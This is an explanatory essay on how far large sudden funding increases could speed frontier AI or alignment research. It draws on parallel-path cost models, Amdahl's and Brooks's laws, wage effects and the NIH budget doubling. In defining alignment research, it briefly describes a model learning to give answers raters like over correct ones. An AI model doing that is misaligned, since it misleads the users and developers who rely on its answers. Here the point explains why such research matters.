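# How far crash funding can accelerate frontier AI or alignment research

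## What is crash funding, and how is its effect measured?

Crash funding is a sudden, very large increase in research spending, meant to bring a result forward by years. Governments have used it for radar, atomic weapons, the Moon landing and vaccines. Some people now want it for artificial intelligence (AI), either to build more capable systems sooner or to make such systems safe in time. In both cases, the practical question is how much sooner the result would come if a government or a foundation spent ten times as much on the problem next year. Whether the money is worth spending depends heavily on whether it would cut a ten-year wait to four years or only to nine. Hardly anyone expects it to cut the wait to one.

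A crash programme is a research effort that gets far more money and priority than usual so that it finishes by an early date. The early date distinguishes it from a programme that is merely well funded. The phrase comes from American military laboratories of the Second World War. In 1940 the US Army Signal Corps built eighteen radar sets on a "crash" basis, bypassing normal procurement channels. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that ran most American wartime research. It treats urgency as the mark of a crisis, because losses can spiral if nobody contains the problem quickly. OSRD's budget rose 23-fold in two years, from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43.

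A funder in a hurry accepts some waste to get results sooner. Gittins (1997), in *Why crash pharmaceutical research?*, modelled a typical drug project and found that a company facing competition should often assign more scientists than the number that gives the most progress per scientist-year, because the drug arrives earlier even though each scientist achieves less.

Time saved is how much earlier a result arrives than it would have without the extra funding. If a vaccine is ready in 2030 and would otherwise have been ready in 2034, the time saved is four years, regardless of the programme's cost or length. A programme that meets its deadline may therefore save no time, because the result might have arrived by then anyway. It is also possible to save five years while finishing two years late.

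How much a funder can speed up research depends partly on the field's absorptive capacity, meaning how much new money it can spend well in a given period with the people, managers and equipment it can get. (Economists also use the term for a firm's ability to take in outside knowledge.) A field with 200 trained researchers cannot grow to 2,000 within a year. Money beyond what the field can absorb goes into higher salaries and weaker projects, or goes unspent. Even in wartime, OSRD had to ration manpower more than funding, according to Gross and Sampat.

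### Frontier AI and alignment research

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, together with the research that produces them. A model is a mathematical function, with billions or more of adjustable numbers, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. General models can write, program, do mathematics and operate software, unlike systems with a single job, such as reading X-rays. A few companies build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model that was at the frontier two years ago usually no longer is.

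Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, test and run AI models. The chips are designed to do many simple calculations at once, and a large data centre holds many thousands of them. Researchers need compute for their experiments as well as for the finished product. A legislature can multiply a budget much faster than companies can make chips or build power stations.

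A training run is the single long computation that produces a model. The developer feeds in huge quantities of text and other data in batches, and after each batch an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Developers measure a run's size in FLOP, the number of additions and multiplications it performs. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster of chips that performs 10¹⁹ FLOP per second takes a million seconds, or about twelve days. Twice as many chips would halve the time if the work divided perfectly among them.

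Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its goals directly, and the model may learn something other than what they intended. For example, if human raters supply the reward, a model can learn to give answers that raters like instead of correct ones. Alignment researchers look for training methods that avoid this, tests that expose it, and ways to read what is going on inside a model. A method for controlling very capable systems is most useful before anyone builds them, so the field's deadline depends on how soon AI developers do.

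Two kinds of proposal would apply crash funding to AI. A state AI megaproject would pool money, compute and staff under government leadership to build advanced AI early. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a project in 2024, modelled on the Manhattan Project. An emergency alignment programme would suddenly spend large sums on making advanced AI safe before it arrives.

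### More output, an earlier result, or a result at all

Extra money can pay for more research, such as a larger trial or a second prototype. It can also make a result come earlier, or produce one that would never have come otherwise. People who credit a programme with success often don't distinguish between these effects. Falk (2004), in *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D-Subsidies*, calls them scale, acceleration and project additionality, where "additionality" means whatever would not have happened without the subsidy. Of the three, only acceleration is strictly a saving of time.

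Falk's data come from a 2003 survey of companies that had applied to Austria's industrial research fund. Companies that the fund had never rejected said what they would have done if it had, while those it had rejected reported what they actually did.

| After a refusal | Never refused: what they expected (985 firms) | Refused: what they did (421 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the project unchanged | 15% | 22% |
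| Carry out a revised version | 57% | 47% |
| Cancel the project | 28% | 31% |

Of the firms that went ahead with a revised version, 61% took longer over it, 60% made it smaller and 64% got usable results later than planned. As a share of all refused firms, roughly three in ten got their results late, another three in ten dropped the project, and two in ten went ahead with it unchanged. One ordinary grant scheme thus produced all the effects, so a single average for "time saved" would leave out most of what the funding changed.

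The share of refused firms that went ahead unchanged also varied with size. It was 14% among firms with fewer than ten employees, compared with 42% among those with 100 to 249 and 27% among the very largest. These figures are only a rough guide to how the grants affected the winners, since the fund presumably refused the weaker proposals.

Fast Grants, a private scheme that gave scientists quick money for Covid-19 research in 2020, was closer to a crash programme. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports the organisers' survey of recipients. In it, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", which was about what the organisers had hoped for, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. The 64% figure is more striking but weaker evidence, because recipients have a reason to speak well of their funder and the survey, unlike Falk's,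 had no group of refused applicants for comparison.

A deeper problem with the 64% is that a scientist who says "this work would not have happened" is speaking about one laboratory, and another might still have made the discovery. Lindner (2006) points out in *Evaluating the Economic Impacts of Accelerated R&D* that the most likely alternative to a research project is sometimes the same or equivalent research done later by someone else. In that case, the project's effect is to make the benefit arrive earlier.

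The estimated value of a crash programme depends heavily on whether it is credited with a whole discovery or only with the time it saves. Suppose a discovery is worth $1 billion a year for thirty years, and a crash programme delivers it three years early. The programme is worth $30 billion if credited with the whole discovery, but about $3 billion if credited only with the three extra years. Even people inside a project may struggle to estimate the value of saving time. When NIST, the US standards agency, had 28 participants in its Advanced Technology Program interviewed about faster development, only 15 could put a figure on finishing a year sooner. Their figures ranged from $1 million to several billion, with a median of $5.5 million.

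### The date that nobody observes

The time a programme saves is the difference between when a result arrived and when it would have arrived without the programme. Evaluators call what would have happened without the programme the counterfactual, and it can't be observed. Mohsin (2026), in *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*, a research agenda for the Federation of American Scientists, rates this as perhaps the hardest problem in the subject. A specific discovery has no control group like the patients given a placebo in a medical trial, and Mohsin thinks a credible counterfactual may be impossible to establish for basic science.

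Comparing a crash programme with neighbouring fields or countries does not solve this problem, because the programme can affect them too. Knowledge spreads, so a programme in one country can speed up work in another that did not fund it, and the comparison then understates the programme's effect. If a programme slows other laboratories down by hiring away their best physicists, comparing it with them overstates its effect.

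Funders have nonetheless developed a range of qualitative and quantitative methods, and *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024), a review for the British public research funder UKRI, aims to compare their strengths. Some of the best evidence comes from quirks in how agencies allocate money. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) uses one at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Committees organised by scientific topic score grant applications and rank each against others on the same topic. Institutes organised by disease then fund applications in rank order until the budget runs out. A cancer proposal on cell signalling therefore competes with cancer proposals ranked by other committees, and its chances depend on where those proposals happened to rank. Two research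 areas with equally good applications can therefore receive different amounts of money for nearly random reasons.

Azoulay and colleagues compared such areas and estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.3 more patents by private companies. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so counting only patents for the intended disease would miss about half the effect.

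This is good evidence that funding increases research output, but it is much less informative about crash funding. It counts patents rather than measuring how much earlier any particular drug arrived. The accidents also involve modest funding differences between research areas in an established system, whereas a crash programme may multiply a field's budget by ten or twenty, and later doublings of a budget may not have the same effect as the first. Mohsin makes the general point that even a valid natural experiment answers a narrow, local question.

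One study considers a large change in funding, though it is a cut rather than a rise. *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* summarises joint work by Clancy and others that used old review scores to identify the bottom 40% of NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2007, which a smaller agency would have refused. Of the new drugs approved this century, 14 have patents that directly acknowledge support from those grants, and more than half have patents that cite at least one publication the grants paid for. The links are real, but because a citation does not establish that a drug needed the paper, the study cannot show whether the drug would otherwise have arrived at the same time, later or not at all.

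The evidence on very large funding increases is mostly historical, and the historical record is a biased sample. Mohsin notes that agencies have little incentive to record their failures and that more is known about programmes that survived than about those that did not. If, for example, five crash programmes in twenty succeed, and people remember all five successes but only three of the failures, the success rate will seem to be 63% when it is 25%. The people who ran the programmes also often write the first accounts of them. Gross and Sampat rely on such accounts for OSRD but advise reading them with caution, because some of the writers had postwar science policies to promote.

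People also model new programmes on the successes they remember. The planners of Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, explicitly modelled it on the Manhattan Project, and it worked. But in *Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat (2022) agree with earlier critics that the Manhattan Project may be relevant only to certain kinds of problem. Clancy similarly notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the results of careful statistical studies of single programmes may not be representative of public research funding in general.

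The timing of crash programmes also makes their effect hard to measure, because sensible funders put money where success already looks close. Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets because it had "a better chance of being developed during this war". Azoulay and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. If agencies favour the most promising areas, spending and results will rise together even when the spending does nothing.

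Suppose experts think that problems of a certain kind take fifteen years to solve. A funder with good judgement picks one that would have been solved in five years anyway, spends heavily, and has the answer in four. The programme saved one year, but measured against the experts' figure it appears to have saved eleven. The bias can also understate the effect of crash funding. An emergency may force a government to take on a problem that nobody would have chosen for its prospects, and a programme that fails may still have hastened a result that someone else reached later.

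For a past programme, an evaluator can at least narrow the range of plausible effects. They can compare its finishing date with forecasts made before the money arrived, particularly by people with no stake in the funding, and with the date on which a rival team without the money reached the same result. A programme that has not begun has no finishing date to compare, so the evaluator has to estimate the effect from the work itself, starting with which steps extra money can shorten and how quickly the cost of saving each further month rises.

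## What does it cost to finish research sooner?

Once a project is running efficiently, finishing it sooner costs more in total, and each further month saved costs more than the one before. Economists call this the time-cost trade-off. Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer described it in a 1962 book on how the American armed forces developed new weapons. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) recalls three ways they thought a manager could spend more to finish sooner.

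One way to finish research sooner is to add people, although each extra person usually contributes less than the last. Another is to overlap steps, starting one before all the results of the previous one are in. Suppose a drug has a 60% chance of passing a two-year trial, and its factory takes two years to build and costs $100 million. A company that builds the factory during the trial can sell the drug two years earlier if it passes. But there is a 40% chance that it fails, so starting early wastes $40 million on average. The third way is to use parallel paths, in which several teams try different approaches to a problem at once instead of waiting for one to fail before starting the next.

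Speeding up a very slow project can save money, because managers and buildings have to be paid for every month until it finishes. Peck and Scherer's curve allowed for this overhead. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, went further, insisting at a meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest way to develop something was also the cheapest. But once the savings on overhead run out, finishing sooner costs more, and most crash programmes aim to go well past that point.

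### Trying several approaches at once

Researchers often have many candidate solutions and little idea which will work. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for his electric lamp's filament. DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and took five of them further. The American atomic bomb project initially backed five routes to bomb material. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, worked out the cost of speeding up such a search.

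To keep the mathematics simple, Scherer assumed that every approach has the same chance of success, costs the same and takes the same time. Neither the chances nor the costs depend on which other approaches the funder tries, or when. A second success adds nothing to the first.

If each of N approaches fails independently with probability q, the chance that at least one works is 1 − qᴺ. A funder who tries k approaches at a time pays for a second round only if the first k all fail, which has probability qᵏ, and for a third only if the first 2k all fail, which has probability q²ᵏ. The expected number of rounds is therefore 1 + qᵏ + q²ᵏ and so on, which adds up to (1 − qᴺ) / (1 − qᵏ). The expected cost of the search is this number times k times the cost of one approach.

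If ten independent approaches each last one year, cost 1 unit and have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, however the funder schedules them. If the funder runs two at a time and stops after a success, the expected number of rounds is 0.65 / (1 − 0.81), or 3.4, and each round costs 2 units.

| Approaches at a time | Expected length of search | Expected cost | Extra cost per year saved, compared with the row above |
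|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 years | 6.5 units | – |
| 2 | 3.4 years | 6.9 units | 0.1 units |
| 5 | 1.6 years | 8.0 units | 0.6 units |
| 10 | 1 year | 10 units | 3.5 units |

The first three years saved are almost free, because a funder who tries two approaches at a time rarely pays for one that turns out to be unnecessary. The last seven months saved cost about 2 units, roughly thirty times as much per year. Scherer proved that, under these assumptions, the expected cost always rises at an increasing rate as the funder shortens the search.

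The lengths in the table include failed searches, which last ten years if the funder tries one approach at a time. Successful searches take 4.6 years on average at that pace. Running all ten approaches at once therefore shortens the average search by 5.5 years, but brings a successful result forward by only 3.6 years on average.

Finishing sooner raises costs most for a funder who wants to be nearly certain of success. Scherer compared trying every approach in one period with spreading the same approaches evenly over 25 periods. Trying them all at once multiplied the expected cost by 1.4 for a funder content with a 50% chance of success, and by 4.3 for one who wanted a 99% chance and so had to plan many more approaches.

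How far a funder should go depends on how much an earlier answer is worth. If each year cut from the search in the table is worth 1 unit, the funder should try five approaches at a time, because going from five to ten costs 3.5 units per year saved. If a year is worth 5 units, trying all ten at once makes sense. Even then, splitting the work into rounds can be better when each approach is unlikely to succeed. In 2011 Scherer calculated the most profitable plans for approaches with a 1% chance of success each. Two rounds were much more profitable than one, while a third and fourth added little. For one level of benefits, the best one-round plan used 108 approaches and had a 66% chance of success. The best two-round plan allowed for up to 174 and had an 83% chance, but was expected to take 1.4 years instead of one.

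### Learning, shared mistakes and rivalry

Researchers usually learn something from failure. Suppose that in the ten-approach example each failure raises the chance of success of every approach tried afterwards by two percentage points. A funder who tries the approaches one at a time now has an 88% chance of success, and the search takes 5.5 years and costs 5.5 units on average. A funder who tries all ten at once can't use the lessons from any failure, so the chance is still 65% and the cost still 10 units. Trying two at a time gives an 87% chance of success and takes an average of 3.1 years and 6.1 units, while trying five at a time gives an 81% chance. Learning from failure therefore weakens the case for the most extreme crash programmes, but it is a weak argument against running two or three approaches together.

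A mistake shared by all the approaches is more serious. If all ten depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, all ten will fail, and running them together only makes them fail sooner. The funder usually doesn't know whether the approaches share such a flaw. Suppose they all rely on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and that each has an independent 20% chance of working if it is true and no chance if it is false. Any single approach still has a 10% chance of working, but the chance that at least one of the ten works is 45%, down from 65% if they were fully independent. Doubling the number of approaches to twenty raises it only to 49%, compared with 88% for twenty fully independent approaches.

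If every approach depends on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, trying more approaches cannot raise the chance of success above 50%. But a funder who tries them one at a time can learn from the failures. After five failures, the probability that the assumption is true has fallen from 50% to 25%, and the funder can spend the remaining money looking for a different idea.

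Scherer thought a single organisation was especially likely to have this problem, because its teams tend to keep to the fairly narrow range of approaches its scientific leaders favour. His example was the Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks, which protect a missile's warhead by absorbing the heat of re-entry. Ten teams under one director may therefore amount to far fewer than ten independent attempts.

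Scherer also gave reasons why running approaches at the same time might make them cheaper or more likely to work. Teams can exchange ideas, programmes can afford some specialists and equipment only above a certain scale, and competition may make people work harder. Because of these effects, speeding up a very slow programme a little could make it cheaper. Scherer doubted that they would reverse the trade-off between speed and cost in general, but admitted that there was little evidence either way. He thought that researchers learn more from finished work than from work still in progress, and that competition motivates them most when they have only a few rivals.

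In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson published an example in which a second parallel path saves both time and money. The Air Force wants a new fighter, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A prototype has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. On average, the project takes 58 months and costs $90 million with one prototype, but takes 50.8 months and costs $88 million with two in parallel, because the second prototype makes it less likely that the Air Force will have to finish a poor design.

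Scherer replied that Nelson had left out the option of building a second prototype only if the first proved poor. A funder who does this, and builds at most three, spends $80.4 million on average and waits 65.7 months. The two-prototype plan is about 15 months faster and costs $7.6 million more. Finishing sooner therefore does cost more under this comparison, but only about half a million dollars for each month saved.

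Parallel paths are also worth more when successes differ in quality. With fifty approaches that each have a 5% chance of working, there is a 92% chance that at least one will work and a 10% chance that five or more will, letting the funder choose the best. In many fields the best result is worth far more than the typical one. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations accounted for between 48% and 93% of total profits in the samples that he and others had studied. A funder in such a field may want to keep trying many approaches even after one succeeds.

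### Steps that money cannot shorten

In the ten-approach example, getting an answer takes at least a year on any budget, because every approach takes a year. Most projects have a similar minimum time. A serial bottleneck is a step that must wait for an earlier one and that more money cannot shorten much. For example, testing whether an implant lasts five years in the body takes five years, and the test cannot begin until someone has designed the implant.

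Suppose a project would take ten years, and four of those years cannot be shortened. If extra money doubles the speed of everything else, the other six years become three and the project takes seven. Doubling the speed again saves another eighteen months, and doubling it a third time saves nine months. Even if everything else went a hundred times faster, the project would still take slightly more than four years. So when 40% of a schedule is fixed, no budget can speed the project up by more than 2.5 times, which is 1 divided by 0.4. If only 10% is fixed, the limit is ten times.

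Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show how little some programs gain from extra processors. John Gustafson answered in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems instead of solving the same one faster. Research funders can also take on larger projects, for instance by paying for a bigger trial when they cannot shorten it, but this does not produce the result sooner.

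The fixed share of a schedule is also partly a choice. The company that built its factory during the drug trial ran two steps at once that are normally done in sequence, and accepted the risk of waste. Before concluding that 40% of a project is fixed, a funder should ask which steps need an earlier result and which are delayed only because starting early might waste money.

### Adding people to a late project

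Extra staff can even delay a project. Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. He had added programmers when an operating system project he managed at IBM fell behind, and later concluded that this had made the delay worse. New people need time to become useful, and the existing staff have to stop work to teach them. A larger team also has more coordinating to do, since ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and twenty form 190.

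Adding people late in a project can delay it, even if adding them earlier would have sped it up. Suppose ten programmers have four months of work left, and their manager adds ten more. For two months the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original team's time, so the team finishes one month's worth of work instead of two. If coordination then reduces everyone's output by 30%, the twenty programmers need another 2.1 months, and the project finishes slightly later than it would have without the newcomers. If the manager instead adds them when two years of work are left, the project finishes in about eighteen months.

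Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", and the statistical evidence on team size is mixed. Earlier studies disagreed despite using similar data and methods, and some found that output grew in proportion to team size or even faster. Partly for this reason, *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) assembled a very large set of projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which replicates the work, the 2022 paper found that output per person fell as teams grew, on every measure of productivity it tried.

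That finding is weaker than Brooks's law. If a team doubles and each member produces 20% less, the team still produces 60% more. How a team divides its work may matter as much as its size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), which reviews this literature, describes research in which productivity was higher when a few developers did most of the work and incorporated occasional contributions from everyone else. Brooks recommended a similar arrangement, a "surgical team" built around one lead programmer. For a crash programme, this is a reason to hire early and to give new people separate problems where possible, since adding them to a team close to finishing may gain nothing.

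### What happened in real projects

Economists measure how steeply cost rises as a project is shortened by the elasticity of cost with respect to time, which is the percentage change in cost when the project's duration rises by 1%. If the elasticity is −1, a project that takes 1% less time costs about 1% more. If it stayed at −1 at every speed, ten times the budget would cut a ten-year project to one year. At a constant −2, the same budget would cut the project to about three years, and at −3 to a little under five.

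The elasticity is unlikely to be constant, however. In the ten-approach example, it is only about −0.1 when the funder goes from trying one approach at a time to two, and about −0.5 when going from five to ten. That search takes at least one year, so once it is down to a year, further spending saves no time.

Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, studied 29 new products. They examined what determines the elasticity of cost with respect to time, and how far the firms overlapped the stages of development. They also calculated the development time that would have maximised each firm's expected profit, and compared it with the actual time. The calculation relies on estimates from managers, who knew their projects well but could only guess what a faster version would have cost.

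*Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (Teece 1977) studied twenty projects in which firms set up factories abroad with American technology, and found that faster projects cost more. Cost was more sensitive to time in large projects, those run by larger firms, and those using technology that had not yet been used commercially. The last result is the most relevant to research because it suggests that speed costs more when the work is unfamiliar. But even the newest technology in the sample was developed enough to build a factory around, and twenty projects are too few to show much about any one influence.

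*Time Compression (Dis)Economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018), a much larger study, found nearly the opposite. It estimated the elasticity for 459 oil and gas investment projects worldwide between 1997 and 2010. On average, a firm could have saved $6.3 million on a project by finishing it one month sooner. Going faster would have cost more in only 12% of the projects. In the other 88%, a shorter schedule went with a lower cost, as Schriever had claimed for missiles.

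Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida think that most of the projects were wasting time, and that the trade-off exists but is less common than economists had assumed. Firms saved time more efficiently if they were larger, had more experienced managers, spent more on research, or worked in richer or more stable countries. This fits Peck and Scherer's curve, on which the trade-off appears only after a project has eliminated its waste. A funder should therefore be careful about who gets the money, because a bigger budget does not make a disorganised project efficient, and better management might bring the result forward at no extra cost.

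These studies are most useful for planning the later stages of a crash research programme, when researchers have an approach that works and need to turn it into a product or build it at scale. They are much less informative about the search for that approach, because the firms already knew what they were trying to build and had good reason to think it possible. They were also single firms making ordinary commercial decisions, so their experience cannot show what happens when a government multiplies a whole field's budget by ten.

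Scherer's model fits research better because it allows for failure, but it too assumes that someone can list the approaches before the search begins. Edison, for example, could buy 1,600 materials and test them. If nobody can yet name a promising approach, the money must first pay for finding one, and neither the model nor the measured elasticities indicate how long that will take.

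## How much extra research does extra money buy?

When a government multiplies a whole field's budget, research grows by less than the budget does. A single firm can hire fifty more engineers without changing the market salary, but hiring across a whole field pushes salaries up, so some of the money goes to higher pay for people who were going to do the work anyway. Some also pays for work that another team is already doing, and progress becomes harder as the field uses up its easier ideas.

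### Higher pay for the same people

Most spending on research and development (R&D) goes on salaries, and a scientist takes years to train. Suppose a country has 1,000 physicists who each earn $100,000. The government employs 400 of them and private firms employ 600. The government doubles its salary budget from $40 million to $80 million, firms keep spending $60 million, and nobody new can become a physicist in time. Total spending on the same 1,000 people is now $140 million, so pay rises to $140,000. The government can then employ 571 physicists and the firms 429. The government has doubled its spending to get 43% more physicists, while the total number working in the country hasn't changed.

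Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data to show that federal R&D spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, particularly in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary that draws on the paper. This difference makes it less likely that pay was rising for all technical staff.

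Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research federal spending produces may be 30% to 50% too high because they count higher pay as extra research. An estimate that is 50% too high shows $1.50 of research for every $1 actually added. On these figures, higher pay accounts for 23% to 33% of the apparent effect.

The loss could be larger in a crash programme, because demand for staff rises much faster than in an ordinary budget. The loss should shrink over time as more researchers become available. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, expect higher pay to attract more people into science eventually, and a rich country can also recruit abroad. But a student who chooses physics because of this year's salaries will not run a laboratory for a decade or more. Recruits from abroad arrive sooner, but the research they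 leave behind slows down, which may not matter to a funder who cares about only one urgent result.

Scientists in neighbouring fields are another source of staff, but persuading them to move is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the NIH invited applications for money set aside for topics it had chosen. Myers estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depended on the money available, the topic's similarity to the scientist's earlier work, and the number of rivals the scientist could expect. More money attracts more rivals, which deters some scientists, so an analysis that ignored rivals would underestimate how much scientists care about money.

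Even with this correction, money had a weak effect on scientists' direction. Moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). In a later lecture, *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) gave the elasticity as about 0.1, which means that 10% more expected funding shifts a scientist's direction by about 1%. Similarity to earlier work mattered far more. Being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

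Myers found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, perhaps by enough to offset the extra cost. According to the lecture, the winners' changes of direction lasted, but the results apply only to targeted funding on the scale the NIH then used. A programme many times larger would soon run out of people whose work was already close to the topic, and would have to pay more to attract others.

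### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The money left after higher pay buys real research effort, but twice the effort rarely produces twice the progress. The economist Charles Jones set out a widely used equation for this in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge in a field, and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work, and δ is a constant that sets their overall productivity. The exponents λ and φ determine how that rate changes when effort or knowledge increases. Economists now use the same equation for AI research. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it with estimates specific to that field.

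The exponent on effort, λ, is the duplication parameter, which is the elasticity of the rate of progress with respect to research effort at a given moment. Doubling effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this loss "stepping on toes". Two researchers may unknowingly make the same improvement to inkjet printing, or two companies may deliberately race for one patent. In practice, weaker projects and less able recruits would also lower λ.

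The exponent on knowledge, φ, measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. It is raised by researchers' ability to build on what others have found and lowered by their tendency to find the easy things first. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers can keep knowledge growing by the same percentage every year. If it is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help, but each doubling of knowledge takes more work than the last. If it is below 0, adding a fixed amount of knowledge gets harder as knowledge grows.

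Suppose a funder multiplies a field's budget by ten and 30% of the money goes on higher pay. The other 70% buys seven times the original research effort. If the rate of progress scales with effort to the power λ, and λ is 0.5, progress runs √7, or about 2.6, times as fast. The value 0.5 is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

| λ | Speed with twice the effort | Speed with seven times the effort | A ten-year wait becomes |
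|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 7 times | 1.4 years |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 4.3 times | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2.6 times | 3.8 years |
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 6.1 years |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that effort would otherwise have stayed constant, that the new researchers all start on the first day, and that no step has a fixed length. In the 0.5 case, duplicated work lengthens the wait much more than higher pay does. The wait would be 3.2 years instead of 3.8 if pay did not rise, and 1.4 years if no work were duplicated.

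The last column does not depend on φ, because reaching a given level of knowledge means solving the same problems with or without the extra money, and the larger field solves them 2.6 times as fast. φ does affect how far the field gets in a fixed period. Suppose φ is 0 and a field would normally have doubled its knowledge in ten years. At 2.6 times the speed, it ends the decade with 3.6 times its original knowledge, which is 1.9 doublings instead of the 2.6 it would have achieved if ideas did not get harder to find. A funder with a specific goal should therefore worry mainly about λ, although φ helps determine how distant the goal was at the start.

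*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of this question, compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. In every case it examines, effort rose while progress per researcher fell. Its leading example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the number needed has doubled roughly once a decade.

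Chips improved no faster with 18 times as many researchers, but progress would have slowed without the increase. If λ is 0.5, a chip industry that cut its research staff today to its size in the early 1970s would advance at about a quarter of its present speed.

A funder also can't work out λ from the chip figures alone. In Jones's equation, knowledge grows at a steady percentage rate only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals (1 − φ) times the growth rate of knowledge. Chip density grew by about 35% a year and the number of researchers by about 7%, so (1 − φ) is about a fifth of λ. A λ of 1 with a φ of 0.8 fits these figures, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a φ of 0.9. But seven times the effort would make progress seven times as fast in the first case and 2.6 times as fast in the second. Decades of steady growth therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a sudden increase in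 effort, which is what a crash funder needs to know.

### The NIH doubling

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress and two presidents raised the NIH's annual budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion. This was a test of what happens when a large, established field gets much more money quickly and the growth then stops. It was not strictly a crash programme, since it had no single goal or deadline, and the increase was much smaller than OSRD's 23-fold rise in two years.

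Freeman and Van Reenen put the increase at 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, compared with 40% over the previous decade. Adjusted instead for the prices that biomedical researchers pay, including salaries, the increase was 66%. Research costs rose faster than consumer prices, which absorbed about an eighth of the real increase, though some of that difference would probably have arisen without the extra funding.

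Growth in the budget then fell to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007. Adjusted for inflation using the biomedical index, the budget was 10.9% smaller in 2007 than in 2004. The NIH's main grant, the R01, funds an individual scientist and a small team. Freeman and Van Reenen give the figures for R01s and equivalent grants.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards to first-time applicants | 1,484 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
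| Success rate of first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Awards to previously funded applicants | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate of previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

The number of awards rose by only 19% during the doubling, partly because grants became larger. *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* found that the average real cost of a research project grant rose in those years and fell afterwards. By 2006 the NIH was making fewer of these awards than before the doubling, even though its budget was still far larger.

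Success rates fell so sharply because applications kept rising after the doubling ended. They grew by 21% in the five years of the doubling and by another 18% in the next three. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* likewise finds that the steepest growth came just after the doubling. Laboratories had taken on staff, and their heads submitted more proposals to avoid losing them. The share of successful first-time applicants who won with their original proposal, without having to revise and resubmit, fell from 61% in 1998 to 28% in 2007. Scientists were thus spending more of their time applying for grants when less money was available.

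Much of the harm fell on young researchers. During the doubling, laboratories hired many more postdocs, who have finished a doctorate but work in someone else's laboratory, while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. When the growth stopped, the new postdocs had few independent posts to move into. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s to get posts in academic research. Established laboratories also came under pressure to cut staff, and the NIH's own laboratories lost 9% of their lead scientists.

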